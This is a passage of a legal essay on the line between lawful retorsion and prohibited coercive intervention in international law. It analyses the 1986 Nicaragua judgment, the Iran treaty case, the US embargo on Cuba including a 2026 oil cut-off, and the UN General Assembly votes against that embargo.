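# The line between lawful retorsion and prohibited coercive intervention

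## Retorsion, countermeasures and the ban on intervention

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no international obligation. A government that objects to another's conduct may recall its ambassador, stop its aid, refuse visas to the other country's citizens or end trade with it. It needs no legal justification for any of this unless it has promised otherwise. International law also bans intervention, which means that no state may coerce another on matters that the other is free to decide for itself. Hardly any government disputes either rule. But losing trade or aid can hurt a country badly enough to change its policy, and that is often why the other government cut it off. The line between lawful pressure and prohibited coercion matters for old embargoes, such as the US embargoes on Nicaragua and Cuba, and for newer US limits on the money, researchers and computing power that reach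 China's AI companies.

### Unfriendly acts and excused breaches

The nearest thing to an official definition of retorsion comes from the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify international law. Its 2001 articles on state responsibility set out the general rules on what follows when a state breaks its obligations. *Countermeasures* (2001), a chapter of the Commission's commentary on those articles, describes retorsion as unfriendly conduct "not inconsistent with any international obligation of the State engaging in it". Its examples are limits on diplomatic relations or other contacts, "embargoes of various kinds" and the withdrawal of voluntary aid programmes. The aid must be voluntary because a state that stops payments it owes under a treaty is in breach of its obligations.

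Nigel White's textbook chapter *Countermeasures and Sanctions* cites a longer list from the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, who added the expulsion of nationals, heavy duties on the other state's goods and strict passport rules. For Cassese, retorsion could answer either a breach of law or a merely unfriendly act. Some trade measures that were once retorsion may now breach a treaty. In 1933 the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht wrote that a state without a commercial treaty was free to keep foreign goods out altogether, but most trading states now belong to the World Trade Organization, whose rules limit duties and import bans.

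Unlike retorsion, a countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but that the law excuses because it answers another state's earlier breach. The term dates from a 1978 arbitration between the United States and France, which White recounts. The American airline Pan Am had begun changing to a different type of aircraft in London on its way to Paris. France thought this violated the two countries' air services agreement and stopped the passengers from getting off in Paris. The United States then prepared to bar certain flights that the agreement entitled France to operate. The arbitrators held that the agreement allowed the change of aircraft and that the American response was a permissible countermeasure.

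Under the Commission's commentary, the injured state must demand compliance and offer to negotiate before it takes countermeasures. The countermeasures must target only the wrongdoing state, involve no force, respect fundamental human rights, and be proportionate, temporary and as far as possible reversible. If the injured state has misjudged the original breach, it is responsible for breaching its own obligations.

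The Commission attached none of these conditions to retorsion. A state may therefore have to give notice and offer talks before it suspends a minor treaty right, but it can cut off all trade overnight if no treaty protects that trade. White finds it odd that the less regulated measure can do more damage, and attributes this to underdeveloped law.

Lawyers disagree on whether retorsion has limits of its own. White quotes Elisabeth Zoller, who wrote in 1984 that the international legal order does not limit it. White argues that necessity and proportionality still apply, as do general principles such as non-intervention and basic human rights. Applying necessity and proportionality is hard to reconcile with the Commission's articles, which require countermeasures to be proportionate but do not cover retorsion. The argument from general principles is much stronger, because an act that violates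 human rights or the ban on intervention breaks an international obligation and so is not retorsion by definition.

"Sanction" is a looser term than "retorsion" or "countermeasure", and the International Law Commission called it imprecise. When the UN Security Council orders sanctions, member states must carry them out. Unilateral sanctions are economic restrictions that one state or a group of states imposes without a Security Council decision. Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *Unilateral Sanctions in International Law* (2023), a paper from a German political foundation, counts the European Union's own sanctions among them.

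A unilateral sanction may be retorsion, a valid countermeasure or simply a breach of international law, so the label "sanction" does not determine whether a measure is legal. In a 2021 statement on cyber operations (reproduced by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia), Norway gave sanctions as an example of retorsion and held that a state may use retorsion whether or not anyone has violated international law. Many UN resolutions call the same kind of measure "unilateral coercive measures", a term that presumes that they are coercive, which is part of what is in dispute.

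### Custom and the duty not to intervene

The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force between states and bars the UN itself from intervening in domestic matters, but none of its articles forbids one state from intervening in another by economic or political means. That prohibition rests mainly on custom, the unwritten law that states make through their conduct.

The Commission's account of how to identify custom, annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019), requires separate evidence of two elements. The first is a general practice, which must be widespread, representative and consistent but need not be old. The second is *opinio juris*, meaning that states follow the practice out of a sense of legal right or obligation. Governments around the world roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but this is not customary law because none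 of them thinks the law requires it.

Under the words "right or obligation", a government that imposes an embargo and claims a right to do so supplies evidence that embargoes are lawful, and one that protests an embargo supplies evidence that they are not. Silence can also count as evidence if a state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is still forming can avoid being bound by it.

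General Assembly resolutions cannot create customary law by themselves, but they may be evidence of it or help it develop. Their weight as evidence depends on what governments thought they were doing when they adopted them, and on whether state practice is consistent with them.

The UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970) without a vote, as a statement of law. Its closing part describes the Charter principles it sets out as "basic principles of international law". The International Court of Justice has since relied on it as evidence of customary international law.

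The Declaration sets out the non-intervention rule in two paragraphs. The first denies states, alone or together, any right to intervene in another's internal or external affairs "for any reason whatever", even by indirect means. It also condemns armed intervention and other forms of interference against a state's "political, economic and cultural elements".

The second paragraph deals with pressure short of force. It forbids states to coerce one another through economic, political or other measures, or to encourage such measures, "in order to" make the target subordinate "the exercise of its sovereign rights" and to gain "advantages of any kind" from it. The preamble adds a duty to refrain from economic coercion aimed at a state's political independence or territorial integrity.

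Several details of this wording bear on embargoes. The rule names economic measures, so it is not limited to military action and espionage. It covers groups of states, as well as any state that encourages others to apply the pressure. The phrase "in order to" means that the measures must have a purpose. Because "and" joins the subordination of sovereign rights to the securing of advantages, the rule, read literally, requires the coercing state to seek both.

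Elsewhere, the Declaration provides that states "should" co-operate in science and technology. This wording is softer than the "no State may" of the paragraphs on intervention, and it is a weak basis for claiming a right to another country's technology.

Because the ban covers intervention "for any reason whatever", a state cannot admit to coercive intervention and then plead that it acted for democracy or peace. Arguments about whether pressure was justified therefore tend to become arguments about whether it was intervention at all, which requires two elements.

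One element of prohibited intervention is interference in a state's reserved domain, meaning the matters on which international law leaves it some freedom to decide. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice described these as matters each state may "decide freely". They include foreign policy and the choice of a political and economic system.

A state's reserved domain shrinks as the state takes on obligations. A government that has joined the treaty banning chemical weapons cannot call its stockpile an internal affair, so pressure to destroy the stockpile does not intrude on a choice it was free to make, though the pressure may break some other rule. But a subject can remain in the reserved domain even when some law applies to it. A country that has promised to cut its emissions, without promising how, may still choose between wind farms and nuclear plants, and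 pressure on that choice does intrude on the domain.

The other element is coercion, which turns interference into prohibited intervention. No treaty or court has defined it. There is little doubt that an invasion is coercive and that an ambassador who argues a case without threatening anything is not. There are two main tests for the many cases in between. Under a demand test, an act is coercive if it backs a demand with threatened or inflicted harm. Under a control test, it is coercive if it takes away the target's ability to carry out its own choice, even if no one made a demand.

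### Lawful means and a coercive purpose

In 1973 and 1974 Arab oil producers refused to sell oil to states that supported Israel. The embargo looks like retorsion because a state may ordinarily refuse to sell its oil if it has no obligation to sell. But it also looks like intervention, since the producers meant to change other governments' policy towards Israel and the Palestinians, and foreign policy lies within the reserved domain.

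Someone defending such an embargo can cite the Commission's commentary, which places acts of retorsion outside the law of countermeasures "whatever their motivation". But this applies only "so long as" the acts are compatible with the acting state's international obligations, which include the duty not to intervene. Strictly speaking, then, an embargo that amounts to intervention is not retorsion, even if its means are ordinary. A lawyer can call an embargo retorsion only after checking it against every other rule, and using the label at the outset assumes what the argument has to prove.

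That refutes a bad argument for embargoes, but it does not show that lawful refusals to trade or pay can be coercive in the legal sense. The jurists whom White surveys disagree sharply on this question. Lauterpacht thought that peaceful means of pressure were unavoidable in a world that had given up war without reaching "the stage of moral perfection", and that forbidding them would invite war instead. He wrote before the Charter and well before the 1970 Declaration, but governments that use sanctions still reason in much the same way.

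In 1972, Derek Bowett proposed a presumption that economic measures not illegal in themselves are lawful unless an improper motive or purpose is proved. White replies that, because the law is so unclear, one could equally presume that measures interfering with another state's sovereign rights are unlawful. In White's view, the non-intervention principle still has a core that forbids coercing a state's political independence, and the oil embargo appears to breach the law as the General Assembly has stated it. But White concedes that state practice does not match the Assembly's declarations, which is a serious concession because customary law requires practice as well as belief.

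Making so much depend on purpose would seem to penalise governments for being open about their aims. A government could lawfully end an aid programme to save money or out of spite, but might break the law if it ended the same programme and said what would bring it back. Domestic law accepts a very similar result in the crime of blackmail. Telling a man's wife about his affair is generally legal, and so is asking him for money, but threatening to tell her unless he pays is a crime in many countries. The wrong lies in using the threat to control his decision. Blackmail law cannot establish whether states have accepted the same principle for their dealings with one another.

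After reviewing practice and resolutions, Omer Elagab concluded in 1988 that no rule of international law categorically makes economic coercion lawful or unlawful at first sight. One has to test each measure against the particular rules that apply to it. White calls this conclusion ambivalent but perhaps accurate. It is at least workable, and it fits the Commission's definition of retorsion, which one can apply only by checking the acting state's other obligations.

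### Three questions for every case

Testing a measure this way means asking whether it breaks some other obligation, such as a trade treaty, whether the target is free to decide the matter on which it is under pressure, and whether the pressure is coercive.

Suppose a rich country has paid part of a poorer neighbour's budget for years. The neighbour signs a defence pact with the rich country's rival. The rich country stops the payments and says it will resume them when the neighbour leaves the pact.

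If a rich country stops voluntary aid because its neighbour has chosen a new ally, it breaches no obligation other than, possibly, the ban on intervention. If a treaty guaranteed the payments for another five years, stopping them is a breach, and it can't be justified as a countermeasure because choosing a new ally is ordinarily lawful. Under the ban on intervention, the choice of an ally clearly falls within the reserved domain. That would change if the neighbour had earlier bound itself by treaty to stay neutral, because the rich country would then be pressing it to keep a commitment.

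The third question is the hard one because the two tests suggest different answers. The demand test suggests coercion, since there is both a demand and harm, though a threat to cut one per cent of the budget is very different from a threat to cut forty. The control test suggests there is no coercion, because the neighbour is poorer but can still keep its pact. If the rich country had stopped paying without mentioning the alliance, there would be no explicit demand either, and a lawyer for the neighbour would have to infer one from the timing.

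## The United States embargo on Nicaragua and the 1986 judgment

In the 1980s the United States stopped aid to Nicaragua, whose government's politics and alliances it disliked, then cut its purchases of Nicaraguan sugar and finally ended all trade. It also backed an armed rebellion. Nicaragua sued over all of this, and in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) the International Court of Justice held that supporting the rebels was unlawful intervention but that the economic measures were not, without explaining why it treated them differently.

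### Aid, sugar and the full embargo

In July 1979 a revolution led by the Sandinistas, a left-wing armed movement, drove out Nicaragua's president, Anastasio Somoza. The United States was friendly to the new government at first and gave it more than $100 million in economic aid by January 1981. Congress had required the president to certify, before paying out any money, that Nicaragua was not supporting violence or terrorism in other countries. The White House made that certification in September 1980, after consulting its embassies and intelligence agencies. But Washington came to believe that Nicaragua was helping to arm guerrillas in El Salvador. It suspended the aid in January 1981 and ended it on 1 April. Nicaragua's finance minister put the cost at more than $36 million a year, partly because the decision also affected loans already agreed.

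On 23 September 1983 President Reagan cut Nicaragua's US sugar quota by 90 per cent. Nicaragua's finance minister estimated the loss at $15 million to $18 million, since sugar fetched a preferential price on the American market. Nicaragua also complained that the United States was using its influence at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to block loans.

Reagan imposed the full embargo by executive order on 1 May 1985, declaring Nicaragua's policies and actions an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American national security and foreign policy. The order banned all imports from Nicaragua and all exports to it, closed American ports to Nicaraguan ships and stopped Nicaraguan aircraft from flying to or from the United States.

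Meanwhile the United States was financing, arming and training the contras, rebels who wanted to overthrow the Sandinistas. In early 1984 people in its pay laid mines in or near Nicaraguan ports without warning shipping. Nicaragua sued the United States that April, more than a year before the embargo. The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction, lost that argument in November 1984 and took no further part in the case. The judges therefore heard no American defence of the economic measures.

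### Intervention by funding rebels

The Court first held, in paragraph 202, that customary law forbade intervention, although breaches were "not infrequent". It relied partly on texts that the United States had accepted. The United States voted for the UN General Assembly's 1965 declaration against intervention but called it "only a statement of political intention and not a formulation of law". It made no such statement about the 1970 Declaration, which repeated its essential points.

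The two elements of prohibited intervention, interference in the reserved domain and coercion, come from paragraph 205 of the judgment. The judges called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention and found it "particularly obvious" where a state uses force, either directly or by supporting armed groups in another country. But they defined only the aspects of the rule relevant to the dispute, which they regarded as mainly about armed intervention, and left coercion undefined.

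Many states had backed rebels abroad, and the Court considered whether this had weakened the rule against intervention. In paragraphs 206 to 209, it held that the rule was not weakened, because governments had not claimed a legal right to intervene in this way. The United States had given political reasons, such as another country's ideology or the direction of its foreign policy. Its legal argument was collective self-defence, which allows a state to use force to help another that is under armed attack.

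The Court rejected the self-defence argument. In paragraph 241 it found that the United States, by supporting the contras, had intended to coerce Nicaragua on matters that Nicaragua was free to decide. It did not need to settle whether the United States wanted to overthrow the government or only to change its policies. The Court considered that a state intervenes if it helps armed bands trying to overthrow another state's government in order to coerce that state. It held in paragraph 228 that merely funding the contras was "undoubtedly" an act of intervention, though not in itself a use of force.

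Nicaragua argued that the economic measures were also intervention, in an "indirect" form. Its counsel conceded that some were not unlawful in themselves but argued that together they added up to a systematic violation. The Court dealt with this in two paragraphs. Paragraph 244 lists the measures and summarises the argument. It dates the sugar cut to April 1981, apparently by mistake, since paragraphs 124 and 276 give September 1983. In paragraph 245 the Court set aside any breach of world trade rules as apparently outside its jurisdiction, then declined to find a breach of the non-intervention rule in "such action on the economic plane as is here complained of".

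This is odd, because the economic measures and the support for the contras seem to have had the same purpose. Three weeks before the embargo, Reagan reported to Congress that American policy had "consistently sought to achieve changes in Nicaraguan government policy and behavior". The Court quoted this when it considered American support for the contras. It also held that Nicaragua was free to choose its ideology, its alliances and even the size of its armed forces, so most of what the United States objected to lay within the reserved domain.

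Nicaragua was not free to arm rebels in El Salvador, since that would be unlawful. An embargo aimed only at stopping the arms would therefore not have pressed Nicaragua on a matter it was free to decide. But the Court did not use this point to explain paragraph 245 of its judgment, and the point would be hard to reconcile with the finding that the United States meant to coerce Nicaragua on matters of free choice.

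### What paragraph 245 could mean

Lawyers can read the Court's silence in at least three ways. The broadest reading is that economic pressure is never coercion.

Marko Milanovic, in *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law* (2023), describes a view, which he links to the work of a scholar named Pomson, that coercion is a closed list of acts that states have agreed to condemn: using force, threatening force and supporting armed groups in another country. An embargo is not on the list. An advantage of a closed list is that governments know in advance what they may not do. The list also matches the Court's decisions, since Milanovic notes that support for rebels is the only coercion short of force that the Court has identified.

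However, the view that economic pressure can never be coercive is a weak reading of the 1986 judgment. The Court called coercion "particularly obvious" when a state uses force, which implies that there are less obvious cases. It drew on the 1970 Declaration, which names economic measures. In paragraph 192 it also quoted a 1972 resolution in which the Organization of American States reaffirmed its members' duty not to use economic measures to coerce one another. Finally, the judges limited paragraph 245 to the action "here complained of", which they would probably not have done if they had ruled out economic coercion altogether.

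Milanovic objects to the closed list on broader grounds, mainly that it can't cover anything new until states agree to add it. He would treat coercion as a general idea with a clear core and uncertain edges, like a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover electric scooters. Nearly every government that has published a position on cyber operations gives some kinds of election interference as an example of prohibited intervention, yet hacking a vote count requires no armed group. A defender of the list could answer that states have added an item, but the list then loses much of its certainty, because most states have published no position and no one can tell how many must do so before an item counts as added.

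A narrower reading of paragraph 245 is that the pressure on Nicaragua was too weak to be coercive. The finance minister's estimates put the lost aid and sugar at tens of millions of dollars. Production losses between 1981 and 1984, which the Court discussed as damage from the contra war, were about $300 million. Nicaragua could also still trade with other countries, since the United States withheld only its own market. The mines, by contrast, endangered ships of any nationality heading for Nicaraguan ports, and the Court held that laying them was intervention as well as a use of force.

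The difficulty with this reading is that the judges did not measure the pressure on Nicaragua in paragraphs 244 and 245. They did not ask how much of Nicaragua's trade went to the United States or whether it could find other buyers and lenders, and they did not estimate the cost of the embargo. They also did not ask how much money the contras had to receive before the funding became intervention. If the embargo was too weak to count as intervention, a heavier one might be unlawful, but the judgment gives no way to tell how heavy it would have to be.

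Another possible reason is that the Court saw no rule on which states agreed. Milanovic thinks it most likely that the judges were thinking of the evident disagreement among states over economic coercion, including when states drafted the General Assembly's resolutions. This would fit the Court's treatment of support for rebels, where the practice did not weaken the rule against intervention because no government claimed a right to arm them. Governments that impose embargoes generally do claim a right to impose them. However, the Court mentioned no such disagreement in paragraph 245, and elsewhere it treated the 1970 Declaration as evidence of what states accept as law. If disagreement was the reason, paragraph 245 describes only the law as it stood in 1986, and states could change it by agreeing on a rule.

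Disagreement among states probably best explains the Court's silence, since judges who saw no settled rule had good reason to write as little as possible. The explanation that the pressure was too weak to be coercive fits the judgment's wording best. Both may be true, because states could agree that a ruinous embargo is coercive while disagreeing about ordinary ones. A government that relies on sanctions would benefit most from the claim that economic pressure is never coercive, but that claim has the least support in the judgment.

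The control test suggests a reason, which the Court did not give, for distinguishing the embargo from American support for the contras. A foreign power that pays an armed group helps to take part of the country out of the government's control, whether or not it demands anything. An embargo like the American one leaves the government poorer but still able to carry out its own policies. The distinction is much harder to defend under the demand test, because the United States used both to press for a change of policy. The control test can justify the Court's result but does not explain its reasoning, which relied on the American intention to coerce and not on any loss of control.

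### A challenge to the coercion requirement

Each of these readings assumes that intervention requires coercion. An article in volume 106 of *International Law Studies* disputes this, using the drafting records of the three inter-American treaties that first codified non-intervention and the negotiations on the two most influential UN declarations on the subject. It concludes that states never understood coercion as the defining element of intervention. It also finds no basis in this history for the way some governments and academics now define coercion, particularly in cyber operations. If the article is right, the most quoted sentence of paragraph 205 is based on a mistake about what states had agreed.

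The wording of the 1970 Declaration gives the argument some support. Its first paragraph on intervention condemns "all other forms of interference", and only the second mentions measures to coerce. Other bans on intervention may not require coercion either. An annex to the International Law Commission's 2025 report cites Marco Roscini's view that the Charter forbids UN organs to intervene in a state's domestic affairs even by non-coercive means.

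But drafting records are weaker evidence for custom than for a treaty, because custom depends on what states do and believe now. Governments have since adopted the Court's formula. In a statement on cyber operations quoted by Milanovic, the Dutch government wrote that the precise definition of coercion, "and thus of unauthorised intervention", had not fully crystallised, treating the two definitions as a single problem. So even if the Court misread the records in 1986, states may have made its version the law by adopting it.

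Dropping the coercion requirement would also leave the rule without an obvious limit. Governments routinely criticise each other's elections and lobby each other's parliaments, and a ban on every form of interference would cover much of this. *Intervention's Idiosyncrasies*, a 2019 law journal article, objects that people generally portray the rule as either so strict that it forbids economic sanctions or so vague that it is meaningless.

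The article in *International Law Studies* proposes a "unified threshold" for armed and unarmed intervention, under which an act is coercive if it exerts pressure comparable to the scale and effects of an unlawful threat or use of force. An embargo that shut down a country's hospitals and power stations might reach that level, but a cut in a sugar quota would not. On the facts in the judgment, the end of American aid would fall well short. The full embargo probably would too, though this is a guess without a figure for its cost. The proposal would thus supply the reasoning that paragraph 245 lacks.

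Applying the threshold would still be difficult, because force ranges from a shot across a border to an invasion. In paragraph 195, the Court used the words "scale and effects" to distinguish an armed attack from a "mere frontier incident". Anyone who applies those words to an embargo has to decide whether it must resemble an armed attack or a frontier incident. A threat of force is an even less certain standard, since it may do no physical damage. The threshold might also exclude a small payment to rebels, although the Court held that funding the contras was intervention even though money alone was not a use of force.

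### How a friendship treaty made the embargo unlawful

Nicaragua's challenge to the embargo failed under customary law but succeeded under its 1956 Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation with the United States. Treaties of this type are common and protect trade, shipping and the treatment of each other's citizens. Nicaragua argued that a treaty of friendship barred the two states from any unfriendly act against each other. The International Court of Justice rejected that broad reading, holding in paragraph 273 that the treaty required friendship in the specific fields it covered, "not friendship in a vague general sense". States with such a treaty can therefore still use retorsion against each other, as long as they do not break its terms or defeat its object and purpose.

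In paragraph 276 the Court started from a state's freedom to choose its trading partners. A state "is not bound to continue particular trade relations longer than it sees fit", unless a treaty or some other specific obligation commits it to do so. This is the clearest judicial support for treating an embargo as retorsion, and the exception is as much a part of it as the freedom. The Court then applied it to the four economic measures:

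| Measure | Breach of the non-intervention rule | Breach connected with the 1956 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| End of aid, 1981 | No | No: aid was voluntary, and Congress had made it conditional |
| Cut in the sugar quota, 1983 | No | No: the cut did not go far enough to defeat the treaty's purpose |
| Opposition to bank loans | No | No: the link to the treaty was too weak |
| Full embargo, 1985 | No | Yes: it defeated the treaty's purpose and broke Article XIX |

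Article XIX guaranteed "freedom of commerce and navigation" between the two countries and allowed each country's ships into the other's ports. The United States declared the embargo and gave notice to end the treaty on the same day, but the treaty required a year's notice. If the United States had waited out the year before imposing the embargo, it would not have breached the treaty. The notice period had ended by the time the Court gave judgment on 27 June 1986.

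The United States might still have justified the embargo under Article XXI of the 1956 treaty, which allowed measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests". Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main world trade treaty of the time, a state could take action that it "considers necessary" for its security. The Court noted that the 1956 treaty did not include the word "considers", so the judges could decide for themselves whether the embargo was necessary. They found that it was not, because Nicaragua's policies had been consistent, the United States had criticised them for four years, and no evidence showed how they had become a threat to essential security interests in May 1985.

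The embargo probably did not qualify as a countermeasure either. In paragraph 249, which concerns the contras, the Court held that only a state that had suffered from Nicaragua's alleged acts, such as El Salvador, could have responded with proportionate countermeasures. By the same reasoning, the United States would not be able to justify breaching its own treaty with Nicaragua by claiming to act on El Salvador's behalf.

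The Court found against the embargo in two rulings, one on the treaty's object and purpose and the other on Article XIX, each by twelve votes to three. Judges Oda of Japan, Schwebel of the United States and Jennings of the United Kingdom dissented both times. Each ruling also covered the armed attacks on Nicaraguan territory, so the votes do not show what any judge thought of the embargo alone. Oda and Jennings did join the fourteen-to-one majority which found that the mining of the ports had broken Article XIX.

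### Iran and the Treaty of Amity

In May 2018 the United States left the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and announced that it would restore the sanctions it had lifted under that agreement. In July Iran sued under the 1955 Treaty of Amity, Economic Relations and Consular Rights, which the two governments had signed as allies and which neither had ended after Iran's 1979 revolution. The treaty allowed Iran to argue that the sanctions broke specific promises about commerce, and Iran did not have to prove coercion. Without the treaty, the United States could have defended much of its refusal to trade with Iran as retorsion.

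On 3 October 2018 the Court unanimously ordered the United States, until the case was decided, to remove obstacles that its new sanctions had created to exports to Iran of medicines and medical devices, food and farm products, and parts and services needed for civil aircraft safety. The United States announced the same day that it was ending the treaty. As in 1985, it had to give a year's notice, and ending a treaty does not cancel a state's responsibility for breaches committed while the treaty was in force.

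In February 2021 the Court rejected the American objections to its jurisdiction. The Treaty of Amity has an exception for essential security interests much like the one in the Nicaraguan treaty, and the Court again treated it as a defence for the judges to assess, not as a bar to hearing the case. The ruling did not decide whether the sanctions had broken the treaty, and it did not address the question from paragraph 245. The Court's jurisdiction came from the treaty alone, so it could not decide whether the sanctions were coercive intervention under customary law.

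## The United States embargo on Cuba and the dispute over unilateral sanctions

Cuba has no friendship treaty under which it could sue the United States, as Nicaragua and Iran could. Its case against the American embargo therefore rests mainly on customary law, including the question the International Court of Justice left open in paragraph 245 of its 1986 judgment. Cuba has taken that case to the UN General Assembly almost every year since 1992 and has won every vote.

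### A demand about Cuba's form of government

The United States stopped selling weapons to Cuba in March 1958, while the dictator Fulgencio Batista still ruled. The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *CARICOM countries vote in favour of resolution to end US trade embargo* (2025) reports that Washington banned exports other than food and medicine in October 1960, after Fidel Castro's revolutionary government nationalised American oil refineries without compensation. President Kennedy extended the embargo to almost all trade in February 1962.

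Taking foreigners' property without compensation generally breaches international law. If the embargo had broken some obligation to Cuba in those years, the United States could therefore have tried to justify it as a countermeasure, an argument it later lacked against Nicaragua. But a countermeasure must aim to end the breach, and since the 1990s American law has required much more than compensation before the embargo can be lifted.

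The Cuban Democracy Act of 1992 requires the president to take steps to end the embargo after reporting to Congress that Cuba has met certain conditions. Cuba must have held free and fair elections under international observation, given opposition parties time to campaign and committed itself to constitutional change. It must also be showing respect for civil liberties and moving towards a free market.

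The Helms-Burton Act of 1996 wrote the embargo into statute, so a president cannot lift it at will. The president may suspend it once Cuba has a transition government that has legalised all political activity, freed all political prisoners, dissolved the state security department and promised elections within 18 months. That government may not include Fidel Castro or his brother Raúl. The embargo ends permanently only under an elected government that is also moving towards a market economy.

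These conditions fall almost entirely within the reserved domain, because the Court gave a state's political and economic systems as examples of free choice. Cuba may have a legal duty to release people it has jailed for their opinions, and pressure to do only that would not intrude on a free choice. But no general rule obliges a country to adopt a market economy or to keep two named men out of office.

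Coercion is harder to establish. The embargo appears coercive under the demand test, because Congress has published the demand and the embargo inflicts the harm. It did not meet the control test for most of its history, because Cuba kept its one-party state and planned economy for six decades and could trade with Canada, Europe and the Soviet bloc.

### The oil cut-off of 2026

In 2026 the United States went beyond refusing to trade with Cuba itself and tried to stop other countries' oil from reaching the island. According to Just Security's *The United States-Cuba Oil Embargo and International Law*, a legal analysis from that spring, the campaign began after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Washington then directed the new Venezuelan authorities to cut off the oil shipments that had been Cuba's main energy supply for more than two decades.

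President Trump then threatened other suppliers. His executive order of 29 January, *Addressing Threats to the United States by the Government of Cuba* (2026), allowed an extra tariff on goods from any country that sold or gave oil to Cuba, even through intermediaries. The president could relax the order if Cuba or another affected country took steps to "align sufficiently with the United States on national security and foreign policy matters".

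The United States never imposed this tariff. On 20 February the US Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the emergency-powers statute behind it did not authorise tariffs (Covington, *IEEPA Tariffs Terminated Replacement Section 122 Tariffs Take Effect*, 2026). Mexico still stopped its shipments, which observers widely attribute to American pressure.

The United States then moved from threatening tariffs to using sanctions and patrols. In June it sanctioned the Cuban state oil company. According to the Coast Guard, one of its teams stopped a vessel during the summer that it accused of carrying fuel for Cuba. In early September another team boarded the container ship *Grace* in the Caribbean and escorted it to Mexico, where officials found fuel in its ballast tanks (DeCamp, 2026, *US Coast Guard Says It Intercepted Ship Carrying Fuel To Cuba*). By October the United States had intercepted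 90 Cuba-bound shipments of biodiesel worth nearly $3 million, according to CBS News (*U.S. intercepts $3 million worth of fuel shipments to Cuba*). In November it added five Cuban-flagged vessels to its list of blocked property (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Targets Cuba's Oil Tanker Fleet in New Sanctions Crackdown*).

Withholding, or refusing to supply what is one's own, differs from depriving a target of what it already has or can get from others. The Court said in 1986 that a state need not continue trade relations longer than it sees fit. That covers withholding, which is mostly what the embargo of 1962 did. Turning back a tanker or pressing Venezuela to stop its oil shipments is depriving, and a state's freedom to choose its own trading partners does not justify it. The tariff threat combined the two, since the United States would have withheld access to its market from Mexico in order to deprive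 Cuba of Mexican oil.

Just Security accepts the common view that sanctions do not normally amount to coercion, but makes an exception for this campaign. It relies on the combination of the campaign's purpose, which American officials openly described as regime change, and the systematic denial of a whole country's primary energy source. By the spring, blackouts lasted up to twenty hours a day in many areas, and several collapses of the national grid had left about 10 million people without power. Hospitals had put off thousands of procedures.

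This is a much stronger case than Nicaragua's. It easily meets the demand test, and it comes closer than the older embargo to meeting the control test, because a government that cannot maintain its electricity supply has lost some of its ability to carry out any policy. The case is still open to dispute because some lawyers require pressure so strong that the target has no effective choice but to comply, and Cuba has not complied. But requiring actual compliance would protect only states that have already given in, so it makes more sense to ask how much pressure an ordinary government could withstand.

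The boardings raise a separate problem because, on the high seas, normally only the state whose flag a ship flies has authority over it. The Coast Guard would therefore need that state's consent, the master's consent or some other recognised ground to board. When Just Security published its analysis, it knew of no boarding under the Cuban measures and concluded that there was no blockade in the legal sense and no use of force. Regular interceptions weaken that conclusion, since blockading another country's ports counts as a use of force, but two boardings and the seizure of some biodiesel fall well short of closing a coast.

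"There is no blockade," the United States ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the General Assembly in October 2026. Global Issues' *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low* (2026) reports that he cited more than $876 million in American exports to Cuba in the first eight months of the year, as well as shipments from China, Russia, Mexico and the European Union. Those figures count against a claim that the United States has sealed off the island, but they provide little information about oil.

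### Thirty-four votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has passed 34 resolutions against the embargo. Support rose from 59 states in 1992 to 191 in the mid-2010s, when the United States once abstained. It then fell sharply in 2025 and 2026.

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 59 | 3 | 71 |
| 2016 | 191 | 0 | 2 |
| 2024 | 187 | 2 | 1 |
| 2025 | 165 | 7 | 12 |
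| 2026 | 130 | 17 | 25 |

UN News called the 2026 result the weakest in two decades. The Jamaica Observer's *Cuba wins UN vote against US embargo with weakest backing* (2026) called it the weakest in three decades, which fits the earlier tallies better, since 137 states voted in favour in 1996.

Support therefore fell furthest in the year when the pressure on Cuba was greatest. This more likely reflects diplomacy than dozens of governments coming to think embargoes more lawful just as the United States began stopping fuel ships. In July 2026 the Assembly reopened its debate on the embargo at Cuba's request, by 136 votes to 9 with 30 abstentions. Some speakers raised points unrelated to whether the embargo is lawful. Russia's interior minister alleged that someone had put pressure on governments not to support Cuba, and the European Union complained about Cuba's position on the war in Ukraine.

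In the July speeches, governments described the same measures differently. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Resumes Debate on Ending Cuban Embargo*, Singapore, speaking for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, linked the annual resolution to the principles of non-interference and non-intervention. China also spoke of interference in internal affairs. Uganda, for the Non-Aligned Movement, complained of the effects on third countries, and Mali, for the African Group, complained of the collective punishment of a people. The European Union acknowledged the humanitarian harm but added that the embargo was not the only cause.

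The resolutions are compatible with all of these positions. They cite sovereign equality, non-interference and freedom of trade and navigation. Their main specific objection, according to the summary of the latest text in Xinhua's *UN votes overwhelmingly against U.S. embargo on Cuba* (2026), is that laws such as Helms-Burton have extraterritorial effects that undermine other states' sovereignty. A government can vote for them because it thinks the United States is coercing Cuba, or because it doesn't want American law applied to its own companies.

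Some governments have given reasons that have little to do with law. Australia's ambassador, Larsen (2025), said in *Explanation of Vote* that Australia and New Zealand supported the resolution because the embargo restricts open trade and investment. That is a view about trade policy, so it is not evidence of *opinio juris*. Even 191 votes could not by themselves make the embargo unlawful, because the resolutions are not binding.

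### The drafting fight from 1965 to 1974

Developing states have sought a general rule against economic pressure for decades. At the 1945 conference that wrote the UN Charter, Brazil proposed extending the ban on force to economic measures, but the other delegations voted it down. The debate resumed in the 1960s, when newly independent states had become a large part of the UN General Assembly.

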